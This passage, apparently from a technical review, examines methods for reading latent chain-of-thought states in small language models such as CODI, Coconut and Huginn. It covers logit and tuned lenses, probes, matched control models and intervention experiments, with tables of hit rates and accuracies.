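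For these figures, Garcia ranked only the numbers from 1 to 20, so unrelated tokens cannot explain the gap. The angles suggest that the cause is a difference in direction. The average absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the number rows is 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model is about to predict reaches 0.115, so alignment is possible in this space. Garcia also located the count direction in three other ways and describes the cosines as near or below the random level, but two of them, 0.038 and 0.040, are about three times that level. They still correspond to angles of about 88 degrees.

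When the whole vocabulary competes, a second obstacle is that the rows for 1 to 9 are shorter than those of most tokens, which lowers their logits. With the original rows, a digit-counting prompt never gave the correct digit as the top token. Tripling the length of the nine rows without changing their directions raised accuracy to 26.5%, almost exactly the 26.8% the model reached when only digits could compete. Longer rows therefore removed the competition from other tokens but could not correct the direction.

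The gap persists to the top of the network, unlike in the addition study. A probe on the last layer still reaches an R² of 0.974, but the model's output at the last position is correct for only 38.6% of prompts. So the output matrix can fail to show a number even at a position where training has aligned the top layer with tokens.

### The tuned lens

When the logit lens reads a middle layer, it treats everything the remaining layers would have added as zero. If those layers add much the same vector to every state, leaving it out distorts every reading in a similar way. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer l:

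TunedLens_l(h) = W_U LN(A_l h + b_l)

They train A and b so that the resulting distribution matches the model's own top-layer distribution as closely as possible. The unembedding matrix stays fixed, which reduces the number of trained parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, A has about 0.6 million entries per layer, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have 38.6 million.

On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for a sample text before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token under the logit lens was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours certain tokens, and that the tuned lens greatly reduces this bias.

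The tuned lens's training target limits what it can add for latent thoughts. At the top layer, it gives the same reading as the logit lens because there is nothing left to translate. It can correct a mismatch between a middle layer and the top layer, but not one between the top layer and the vocabulary. If a thought encoded Carmen's 30 in a form that decodes to "whereas", a tuned lens trained on such thoughts would learn to output "whereas" at the lower layers too.

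The correction sometimes makes little difference even in ordinary models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the two lenses to judge whether a model writing out its reasoning already favoured the correct answer, and the lenses agreed in at least 99.2% of cases. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports no significant effect from the same substitution, though this was an exploratory run with one random seed. Both studies examined an answer that the model would soon write, and training aligns that kind of information with tokens.

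*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model continue from there. At middle layers, Patchscopes found the correct answer at 24.4% of the reasoning steps where the lens did not, and the reverse almost never happened. The additional layers that Patchscopes runs may have decoded something the lens could not show, or they may have finished the calculation themselves.

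The rules for counting a hit with a tuned lens also vary. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a linear probe and a tuned lens to look for the unstated middle link in two-step questions. The tuned lens scores a hit if the link's first token ranks in the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. With 30 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 60 independent random rankings, one for each layer and position, would produce a hit about 6% of the time.

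### The coda lens on Huginn

Huginn-3.5B is a looped transformer with two opening blocks, four recurrent blocks (R1 to R4) that it runs repeatedly, and two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 passes through the loop, a state goes through 68 blocks. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded the state after each block in two ways. One was the ordinary logit lens. The other, the coda lens, sends the state s through the coda C first:

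z = W_U LN(C(LN(s)))

They gave the model short calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2 and asked for only the answer. On 100 problems, they tracked the rank of the token that the model eventually produced. The rank rose and fell sharply with every pass through the loop. After R4, it was at its worst under the logit lens but at its best under the coda lens. The top five tokens in one example show the same reversal.

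| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across the 100 problems, the top tokens after R4 were almost never numbers under the logit lens but were nearly always numbers under the coda lens. The architecture partly explains this difference, because the coda normally receives only R4's output and so has learned to decode only that. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs from the other blocks because its output has to serve both the coda and the next pass through the loop.

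The coda lens can also compute far more than a matrix multiplication can. Its two transformer blocks can continue a calculation, and their attention heads can bring in information from other positions. A number that appears only under the coda lens may therefore have come partly from the coda.

Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step calculation in 67 problems that the model solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate 6 should rise in the ranking before the final 7. They used each lens on the block where it worked best, R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. With both lenses, the intermediate and final results rose together in the first few passes, with the final result generally ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

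Since the two methods fail on different blocks, their agreement makes it less likely that a poor choice of lens hid the steps. But the model solved only 19% of the full set of problems, and the 67 examples may be simple enough to solve without separate steps. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour research project on the same model, reports that an adapted lens sometimes shows answers improving from pass to pass. Either gradual refinement or separate steps could explain that improvement.

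### Tuned lenses on CODI

A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong applied tuned lenses to the Llama-3.2-1B version of CODI, some trained on ordinary text positions and others on latent positions. The text-trained lens gave more informative lists for latent thoughts, although one would expect the opposite. The latent-trained lenses largely reproduced the top layer's output, and one of them returned the end-of-thought marker at every position from the sixth latent thought on. They also failed to give sensible readings of activations from outside the latent phase.

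The author suspects overfitting, plausibly, since each translator has about four million entries (2,048 × 2,048), whereas 500 problems with six thoughts each would provide only 3,000 latent vectors per layer. But the tuned lens is also trained specifically to reproduce the top layer. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* adds that the main direction of variation in CODI's latent activations seems to track the end-of-thought marker at every latent position. If the marker is that prominent in the states, a lens trained on them could easily learn to output it.

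On the earlier problem about a team that recruits new members, the logit lens showed the intermediate results 8 and 16. The text-trained tuned lens also showed 10, which the author counts as the final answer. The correct answer is 24, so the 10 is not evidence that the thoughts contain the correct answer. It could reflect a mistaken step, such as 8 + 2 instead of 8 × 2, or an association that the lens learned from text.

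*Latent Reasoning Sprint #3* applied the logit lens and a tuned lens to the differences between pairs of latent vectors and found no clear pattern with either. So far, tuned lenses have not revealed correct results in CODI's thoughts that the logit lens misses.

### Nearest neighbours in context

A hidden state may be more similar to a word's hidden vector in a particular sentence than to any row of the unembedding matrix. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use this idea to read image information inside language models, with a method that requires no training. They run about three million image captions through a model and store the tokens' hidden vectors at eight layers. To read a new state, they compute its cosine similarity to every stored vector and list the closest ones with their sentences. For an image patch showing a tall building, the list can include the word "stories"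 from a caption about a building with many stories.

Krojer and colleagues tested the method on 15 models that take images as input. On average, it gave an interpretable result for 68% of image patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5 judged the results and agreed substantially with human annotators. It used a lenient standard, which required only one of five words to describe the patch, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. Leniency alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-5 applied the same standard to the logit lens.

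As with CODI's latent thoughts, nothing directly requires the vectors for image patches to match vocabulary tokens. In the main experiments, a small learned network turns each patch into an input vector, and the loss applies only to the caption that the model writes. The vectors resembled text states from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, even when they had just entered the model.

CODI's thoughts might behave similarly, but Krojer and colleagues did not test latent reasoning. For arithmetic, the stored corpus would need to contain worked solutions instead of captions. The neighbours of a thought holding 30 might then include the 30 in "10 × 3 = 30", and the equation would also show the operation. The method always returns some neighbour, so the similarity scores matter as much as the words.

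### A decoder trained for latent thoughts

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* introduces FLaRe, a model with a separate decoder for its thoughts. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. The reasoning model learns to produce such vectors from the question by refining random noise in several steps. The decoder, built on Llama-3.2-3B, learns to turn the eight vectors back into a written solution.

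The paper checks how often a reading contains every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. For CODI, Coconut and PCCoT (a related method that refines all its thoughts together), it uses the top token under the output matrix.

| Model | Reading method | All results in order |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | Output matrix, top token | 38.5% |
| Coconut | Output matrix, top token | 19.1% |
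| PCCoT | Output matrix, top token | 7.8% |
| FLaRe, first training stage | Trained decoder | 46.0% |
| FLaRe, second training stage | Trained decoder | 48.6% |

Random values of the same length gave at most 0.3%. The models in the table differ along with the methods, so the table does not show that a decoder reads better than the logit lens. FLaRe's thoughts are readable partly because it learns to produce vectors that the decoder can already decode. The criteria also differ, since the decoder has to give each exact number, including the final answer, while the output-matrix reading only has to match a number's first token. A fair test would train a decoder on CODI's thoughts and compare it with the lens on those same thoughts.

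The paper compares two readings of the same FLaRe thought. After the second training stage, the model answers 59.1% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the decoder's written solution is correct for 62.6%. The decoder can therefore recover some answers that the model fails to use. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* warns that the decoder can also turn a slightly wrong thought into a well-formed solution.

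The opposite happens when the model has refined its thought for only one step. In that case, after the first training stage, the model answers 55.3% of questions correctly, but the decoder's solution is right for only 40.6%. The model can use a rough thought that the decoder misreads, although the model also receives the question and the decoder does not.

Another experiment in the paper tests the lens on CODI more directly. The researchers changed a number in a question, ran the model, and transplanted the resulting thoughts into a run on the original question. CODI gave the altered question's answer in 40.3% of the pairs where the edit changed an intermediate result. The top tokens showed the altered values in only about two-fifths of the cases where CODI gave that answer. The thoughts often carried information that affected the answer but did not appear as a top token, though it may have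 ranked second or third.

### Finding a result or computing it

A trained probe may compute the result itself. Suppose a thought in Carmen's problem stores 30 along one direction and 40 along another, and the model has not yet added them. A linear regressor trained to predict 70 can still succeed by adding the two coordinates.

Each method has its own version of this problem, along with things it can miss.

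| Method | What it can miss | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Information off the token directions, or outranked by other tokens | That a token matters because its row is long or it resembles the state by chance |
| Tuned lens | Information that does not affect the top layer's output | A result that later layers usually produce from such states |
| Linear probe | Nonlinear codes, and quantities that nobody chose as labels | A result that is a linear combination of stored values |
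| Coda lens | Information in blocks that the coda never learned to read | A result that the coda computed or fetched from elsewhere |
| Contextual neighbours | Content missing from the stored text | A meaning taken from a distant neighbour |
| Trained decoder | Thoughts unlike those in its training data | A plausible solution completed by the decoder |

Limiting a probe's capacity helps, but the protection depends on the quantity. A linear classifier cannot work out the last digit of a sum from two digits that the state stores separately. The digits 0 and 5 are enough to show this. Each digit contributes separately, so the score for "5" minus the score for "0" has the form

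D(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

For correct answers, D must be positive for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, and negative for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5. But D(0, 5) + D(5, 0) always equals D(0, 0) + D(5, 5), so D cannot meet both conditions. The linear probes in the addition study predict last digits of this kind, so they probably read a result that the model had already computed. The same argument applies to the probes for intermediate states in Liang and Pan's polynomial task.

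Wen and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks as probes. These could in principle learn to add, but they too stayed close to chance until layer 24, so even a powerful probe could not produce the digit from every state. From layer 24 on, a nonlinear probe's success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's, because the nonlinear probe might produce the digit itself by combining information that has only just reached the state.

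The objection applies more strongly to the counting probe. On the averaged states, its R² is already 0.977 at the lowest layer, where the model has done very little processing, so the probe may be assembling the count from traces of the text around each mention. A probe at the last position gives better evidence, because attention has to move the information there. Its R² reaches 0.99 from layer 2 on.

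Control labels, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, test whether a probe can succeed without relevant information in the state. When Garcia shuffled the counts across prompts, the average R² dropped to −0.04, which rules out a probe that merely memorises its training examples. But the shuffled counts can't be computed from the prompts, so a probe that did the counting itself would also fail. A more demanding control would use a quantity that the model could calculate but doesn't need, such as 10 × 5 in Carmen's problem. If a probe recovered that 50 as easily as the 30 and the 40, its success with the other two would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

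Belrose and colleagues train their method on the model's own output, so training does not reward it for learning anything the model has not learned. This also limits it to information relevant to that output, and at a latent position the model never uses the distribution that the output matrix produces.

Held-out data provide another check. Garcia trained a probe on prompts about five kinds of objects, tested it on three other kinds, and reports that the counting result generalises beyond the original template. A probe that relied on words associated with cats would not transfer in this way. For latent thoughts, researchers could instead train a probe on thoughts that reach their results by addition and test it on thoughts that reach the same numbers by multiplication. A probe that adds the operands itself would fail, whereas one that reads a stored result should still work if the model stores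 it the same way in both cases.

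## Control models: do the same readings appear without latent reasoning?

A probe or a decoder can confirm that a thought contains a result, but not that latent reasoning put it there. Coconut differs from an ordinary GPT-2 in its recurrence (the loop that feeds thoughts back), its training on written solutions, its staged curriculum and its extra positions before the answer. Any of these could explain why a 30 appears in Carmen's problem. To find out which one matters, researchers train a matched control, a model that lacks one of these features but is otherwise the same, and read it in the same way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for unrelated solutions has a different purpose, which is to test the reading method itself.

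Let M be the claim that a model reasons by some proposed mechanism, and R a pattern in its thoughts. By Bayes' rule,

P(M | R) / P(not M | R) = [P(R | M) / P(R | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

A high decoding rate in Coconut is evidence only about P(R | M). Estimating P(R | not M) requires controls. If models without the mechanism show the pattern just as often, P(R | M) / P(R | not M) is about 1, and seeing the pattern barely changes the odds that the mechanism is present.

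### Six models on two tasks

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares six versions of the smallest GPT-2, five of them trained separately on ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug.

| Model | How it differs from Coconut | ProsQA accuracy | GSM8k-Aug accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | – | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| Pause model | Learned thought tokens, no recurrence | 95.4% | 26.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | Perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 30.8% |
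| CODI | Different training method | 80.0% | 41.8% |
| Written-reasoning model | Trained to write its steps | 79.0% | 41.9% |
| Base GPT-2 | Pretrained only, no training on the task | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The pause model keeps Coconut's input format and curriculum, but where Coconut would receive its previous hidden state, the pause model receives a learned vector that is the same for every problem. It still computes at these positions, and the answer position can attend to the results, but it cannot feed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. Its thought positions therefore allow at most 12 layers of sequential computation before the answer position, while each pass of Coconut's loop adds another 12.

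Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the recurrence but trains on the current stage 70% of the time and on another stage 30% of the time. The last two models in the table never learned to use thoughts, so the researchers forced thought positions on them. The researchers use these two models to check whether a pattern can come from ordinary training on the task or from the reading method alone.

### Arithmetic: hit rates and alternation

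On GSM8k-Aug, the researchers read the top layer as usual and counted a hit when a decoded token matched an intermediate value in the written solution. The table gives the hit rates in percent.

| Thought | CODI | Coconut | Mixed-stage Coconut | Pause model | Written-reasoning model | Base GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 44.4 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 44.4 | 65.6 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
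| 2 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 40.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 71.6 | 26.1 | 62.2 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 39.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 58.6 | 36.2 | 0.2 |
| All | 41.5 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 62.1 | 28.2 | 0.4 |

The pause model has the highest overall hit rate, although it has no recurrence. It shows more intermediate values than Coconut, its closest match (62.1% against 45.4%), but solves fewer problems (26.4% against 35.7%). A higher hit rate therefore doesn't imply better arithmetic.

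The pause model also exceeds CODI's overall rate, but this comparison is harder to interpret. CODI's average is low because almost nothing is readable at every second thought. At thoughts 0, 2, 4 and 6, CODI is ahead by 9 to 12 points. The pause model's rates barely change from one position to the next, probably because its thoughts barely change either. Copying the previous thought predicts the next one with an R² of 0.87, so the same number may appear several times. The two models differ in training as well as recurrence, since the pause model follows Coconut's curriculum and CODI does not. A matched control for CODI would keep its distillation and replace its latent thoughts with learned tokens.

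Goyal and colleagues explained the alternation in CODI's column as storing operands at one thought and calculating at the next. The written-reasoning model never learned to reason in latent thoughts, but it also alternates, more weakly and with peaks at the same positions. Coconut alternates too, with peaks at the odd-numbered thoughts, so the pattern cannot be specific to CODI's training method. The researchers mention training on written solutions and the set-up of the reading as possible sources, but don't settle the question. One conjecture is that the models carry over the alternation between numbers and symbols in equations such as "10 × 3 = 30". A printed reading of mixed-stage Coconut fits this idea, with operators at the positions that show no result.

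The researchers also measured step alignment, which requires the first thought to show the first step's result, the second thought the second step's, and so on. Alignment falls steeply from the first thought to later ones in every trained model. In CODI it falls from 63.9% at thought 0 to 15.3% at thought 2 and 3.2% at thought 4, and in the pause model it falls from 48.3% at thought 0 to 4.2% at thought 4. The researchers conclude that the thoughts are not an ordered scratchpad.

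That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. In Carmen's problem, the top tokens at thoughts 1, 4 and 6 are 30, 40 and 70, which are in the right order, but none is at the position that step alignment requires. If a CODI model put its results at thoughts 0, 2 and 4, the measure would count only the first. Many problems also have too few steps to fill the later positions, and the narrow error margins there suggest that these problems are counted as misses. The decline rules out one thought per step, but the results could still follow a looser order, such as the one Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backtracking search requires.

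The readings also give little support to the idea that a single thought holds several results, because the pause model shows two or more different intermediate values at more positions (23.1%) than CODI (12.6%) or Coconut (10.7%).

### The same arithmetic readings on Llama

When the researchers repeated the study on Llama-3.2-1B, several of these relations changed.

| Model | Overall hit rate | Accuracy |
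|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Pause model | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Base Llama | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Written-reasoning model | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 9.0% | 51.7% |

Here Coconut exceeds the pause model by 14 points, so recurrence may have made intermediate values more readable. But CODI does no better than a Llama with no training on the task. Mixed-stage Coconut has by far the lowest hit rate but is the most accurate of the four models trained with thought positions, so hit rate is a poor guide to how well these models do arithmetic.

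CODI's strict alternation also disappears. Its hit rate peaks at thoughts 0, 3 and 6, whereas in the Llama CODI model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe read, the results for the medals problem appeared at thoughts 2 and 4. The positions of CODI's results may therefore depend on the training run as well as on the method and the base model.

### The breadth-first claim

On ProsQA, the pattern in question is a search. Hao and colleagues proposed that a Coconut thought can hold several possible next steps at once, letting the model explore a graph roughly as breadth-first search does. Breadth-first search examines all the nodes one link from the start, then all those two links away, and so on, instead of following a single path to its end.

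As evidence, they ended the latent phase early, after one or two thoughts, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each category it could write next. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely category, with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus", which is linked to grimpus and not to lempus, had a probability of 0.87. The model had apparently kept the grimpus branch open even though it had ranked lempus first.

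Three further results supported Hao and colleagues' interpretation. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model also judged categories more reliably when they were close to the end of a path, so postponing a decision could help it choose. Accuracy rose as the model used more thoughts. They described the process as similar to breadth-first search and noted that nothing in the training requires it.

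They also trained their own pause variant. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, close to Coconut's 97.0%, but only 24.1% on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 34.1%. They inferred that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks. But they compared only accuracy, so it remained unclear whether the search pattern also appears without recurrence.

### The search pattern without recurrence

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* fills this gap by comparing Coconut with a pause model. The researchers supplied the word "Every" after k thoughts and measured the probability of each category k links from the start. If recurrence drives the search, Coconut should increasingly favour the correct branch as k grows, and the pause model should do so less. The table shows how often the top candidate was correct, followed by the entropy among the candidates, scaled from 0 (a single candidate)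 to 1 (an even spread).

| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause model | Mixed-stage Coconut | Base GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% / 0.47 | 64.9% / 0.51 | 90.7% / 0.46 | 68.8% / 0.33 |
| 2 | 63.2% / 0.48 | 71.6% / 0.48 | 89.1% / 0.32 | 55.6% / 0.37 |
| 3 | 85.2% / 0.26 | 88.6% / 0.23 | 86.6% / 0.37 | 51.3% / 0.39 |
| 4 | 92.9% / 0.14 | 97.3% / 0.13 | 70.9% / 0.38 | 57.7% / 0.40 |

Coconut shows the expected pattern of an early spread followed by growing confidence in the right branch. The pause model matches it at every depth. Mixed-stage Coconut has the recurrence but shows the opposite trend, starting strong and getting worse. On Llama, the pause model again matches Coconut, while mixed-stage Coconut no longer shows a reversed trend. At least in GPT-2, then, the search pattern follows the training schedule more closely than recurrence.

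After one thought, the combined probability of all the candidates rounds to 0.00 in both Coconut and the pause model, so the apparent spread among them concerns less than half a percent of the total. In mixed-stage Coconut, the combined probability is 0.97. The difference plausibly arises because ordinary Coconut's training ends on problems with six thoughts and no written steps, and by then the model has lost the ability to continue in writing after one thought. Mixed-stage Coconut is still trained to do this. The early "frontier" may therefore reflect what a model can still write rather than what its thought contains.

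The later improvement could also have a simpler cause than search. ProsQA problems need three to six steps, so the answer can first appear among the candidates at depth three, where both models improve sharply. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that, on five-step problems, the answer dominates Coconut's thoughts throughout. A model that already favoured the answer would look undecided at depths one and two and confident afterwards, without searching between the thoughts. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their figures for depth four rest on only 182 problems.

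In the printed ProsQA readings, the logit lens decodes every thought to the answer marker in both Coconut and the pause model, so it shows nothing like a frontier. Attention can also mislead, since base GPT-2 and the written-reasoning model still attend substantially from the answer position to the thought positions, even though neither learned to use thoughts.

### One network, three ways of answering

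In separately trained GPT-2 models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 98.0% accuracy on ProsQA for Coconut and 76.0% for a model that answers immediately. These results alone don't show that Coconut's thoughts do something special. The model that answers immediately was never trained on written solutions, and some latent models made more passes over the data than the models trained to write their steps.

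To remove these differences, they trained 12 networks that can each answer in three modes: immediately, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. All three modes share the same weights and training data. The table gives each mode's lead over the latent mode in percentage points, so a negative number means latent reasoning did better.

| Network | Immediate answer, ProsQA | Immediate answer, GSM8k-Aug | Written steps, GSM8k-Aug |
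|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 0.0 | −0.9 | 29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | −0.2 | −5.9 | 3.5 |
| CODI, Llama | 0.4 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

The 22-point advantage on ProsQA disappears, and on PrOntoQA latent and immediate answers also differ by at most 0.3 points. Training on written solutions seems to teach the network to solve these problems while it reads the question. The original Coconut study is consistent with this, since a variant trained with the staged curriculum but no thoughts reached 95.5% on ProsQA. In the GPT-2 networks, latent reasoning still outperforms written reasoning on ProsQA, by 6.0 points for Coconut and 7.4 for CODI, but immediate answers also have this advantage.

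On arithmetic, written steps score highest in all four networks, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Latent thoughts clearly beat an immediate answer only in the GPT-2 CODI network, but they may still be useful in the other three. Each network uses the same weights for every mode, so training it to answer immediately may have made it use its latent thoughts less. The difference between two modes doesn't show whether one improved or the other got worse. In the original Coconut study, which trained a separate network for each variant, the one without thoughts scored only 21.6% on GSM8k, 12.5 points below Coconut.

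Dilgren and Wiegreffe also don't rule out that the models search while processing the question, or in their latent thoughts when the latent phase isn't cut short. But they found that the logic tasks don't require latent thoughts, which removes the main reason for assuming that the models search in those thoughts.

### What a matching control rules out

If a control shows the same reading as Coconut, that reading does not require recurrence. The pause model's numbers may still come from real calculation in its 12 layers at each thought position, and Coconut may still use recurrence to reach a similar reading. A matching control therefore makes a high score weaker evidence of a special mechanism, but it does not show whether the thoughts contribute to the answer. On arithmetic they clearly can, since removing them at test time cuts the GPT-2 Coconut model's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

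The evidence comes from small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama (1.24 billion), and from two tasks with six latent steps. Each model learned only one of the tasks, so a difference between ProsQA and arithmetic may partly reflect separate training. The controls are also imperfectly matched in places, since the GPT-2 Coconut model for ProsQA trained with batches twice as large as the pause model's. The reported error margins come from resampling the test problems, so they don't capture how much the readings would vary across repeated training runs of the same model.

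## Intervention experiments: which positions and components carry the computation

A control model can show that a reading does not require recurrence, but it cannot show whether the answer depends on the state that was read. To test this, researchers change a state while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. These experiments have found readable states that do not affect the answer, and states that do affect it but are stored outside the vector the lens reads.

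### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers damage a state to test whether it is necessary for the answer. If the model still answers 70 after they delete Carmen's 30 from a thought, that copy of the 30 was not necessary. To test whether a state is sufficient, they use activation patching, which means running the model on two problems, copying a state from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

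A state can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the answer position can either take the 30 from a thought or recompute 10 × 3 from the question. Deleting the thought leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model normally uses that thought. Now suppose one thought holds the 30, another holds the 40, and the model has no other source for either. Damaging either thought makes the answer wrong, but transplanting only one thought from another problem carries over only one of that problem's two values.

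The choice of replacement for a latent state also affects the result. A vector of zeros is an input that did not occur in training, so a wrong answer may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Using a state from another problem of the same type reduces this problem, but that state may share some useful information with the original.

### Removing the thoughts

The simplest intervention skips the latent phase, so the model goes straight from the question to the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* does this with the four models that have trained thought positions. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8k-Aug in percent.

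| Model | GPT-2, with thoughts | GPT-2, without | Llama, with thoughts | Llama, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause model | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

(An appendix table gives 24.8% for the GPT-2 CODI model without thoughts.)

On ProsQA, removal barely changes accuracy for most models. The GPT-2 Coconut model drops from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI stays at 80.0%. Only mixed-stage Coconut drops noticeably, from 96.0% to 91.8%. On Llama, no model's accuracy changes.

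The arithmetic losses do not rise with the hit rates. Among these four GPT-2 models, the pause model shows intermediate results most often but loses only 5 points without its thoughts, while Coconut loses 28. On Llama, the pause model loses 23 points, although its hit rate is slightly lower than on GPT-2.

The GPT-2 mixed-stage model is more accurate without its latent thoughts, reaching 39.1%. Its training kept returning to earlier stages, in which it wrote some or all of its steps, so without thoughts it may write the solution out. The model trained to write its steps has a similar accuracy of 41.9%, which fits this explanation, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

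Removing the thoughts measures how much a trained model depends on them, not how much the task requires them. The Coconut model in the table was trained to answer after six thoughts and falls to 7.7% without them. In the original Coconut study, a similar model trained without thoughts from the start reached 21.6%. Part of the drop to 7.7% therefore probably comes from making the model answer in a format it can no longer handle.

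Thoughts can also make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. The GPT-2 CODI model solves 297 test problems only with its thoughts and another 72 only without them. Coconut solves 391 only with its thoughts and 21 only without them.

Models cannot always solve ProsQA without their thoughts. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer Coconut model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. A shallow network may be unable to follow the links in a single pass over the question, whereas a pretrained GPT-2 has 12 layers in which to do so. However, each ProsQA question offers two categories, so guessing between them would score about 50%. The much lower score suggests that removal also disrupted how the small model produces an answer.

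### Stopping early and zeroing one thought

Early stopping ends the latent phase after k thoughts and makes the model answer immediately. On logic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI almost always reach the same answer even with no thoughts. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied early stopping to Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and the larger Qwen3-4B. They tested the models on GSM8k and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the questions they were able to answer within the first few thoughts. On GSM8k, the share solved often kept rising up to the sixth thought.

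Their measure counts a question as solved from the first k at which the answer is correct, even if a later answer is wrong. The curve can never fall, and lucky guesses raise it. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so six independent random guesses would include the right answer 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The effect is smaller here because a model's answers after successive thoughts are not independent, but the early rise on CommonsenseQA is still weaker evidence than the later gains on GSM8k, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

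Li and colleagues also replaced one thought at a time with zeros and let the rest of the latent phase continue. They measured how often the final answer changed, in either direction. On GSM8k, the rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models, while on CommonsenseQA it mostly stayed below 10%. In several models, replacing the middle thoughts changed the answer most often. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and models built on stronger networks were less sensitive.

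In Coconut, zeroing a thought acts on the same vector that the lens reads, but it does not erase the keys and values that the position has already stored in the cache. A small effect from zeroing therefore does not show that the position did nothing.

Li and colleagues tested how the effect of a change spreads by zeroing thought t, stopping the model at a later thought s, and measuring how far the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had shifted. In models that write their steps, a change mainly affected the next step. In latent models, the effect often skipped the thoughts in between, and in Coconut it frequently went directly from an early thought to the last. Attention to the cache makes this direct route possible. The decoded results may therefore look like a chain (30, then 40, then 70) even when each thought does not depend mainly on the one before it.

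### Causal tracing

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests sufficiency with causal tracing, a form of patching. The researchers run a model on a problem and on a partner problem with a different answer. They then repeat the partner run with some states from the original problem and measure how much of the original output returns:

recovery = 1 − KL_patched / KL_partner

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used here to measure how far an output distribution is from the original. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Recovery is 1 if the patch fully restores the original output, 0 if it has no effect, and negative if it increases the divergence. The table gives the recovery for the GPT-2 models, calculated from the average divergences at the most effective layer.

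| Model | Arithmetic, question patched | Arithmetic, all thoughts patched | ProsQA, question patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 50% | 64% | 88% |
| CODI | 60% | 48% | 93% |
| Pause model | 54% | 43% | 91% |

On ProsQA, patching the thoughts recovers almost nothing in any of the four models, which agrees with the removal results. On arithmetic, patching the thoughts recovers more than patching the question in the two Coconut models. The paper's text makes the same claim for CODI, but the averages are higher for the question. Patching the question also changes the thoughts computed from it, so the question's share includes any effect that passes through the thoughts as well as what the answer position reads directly from the question.

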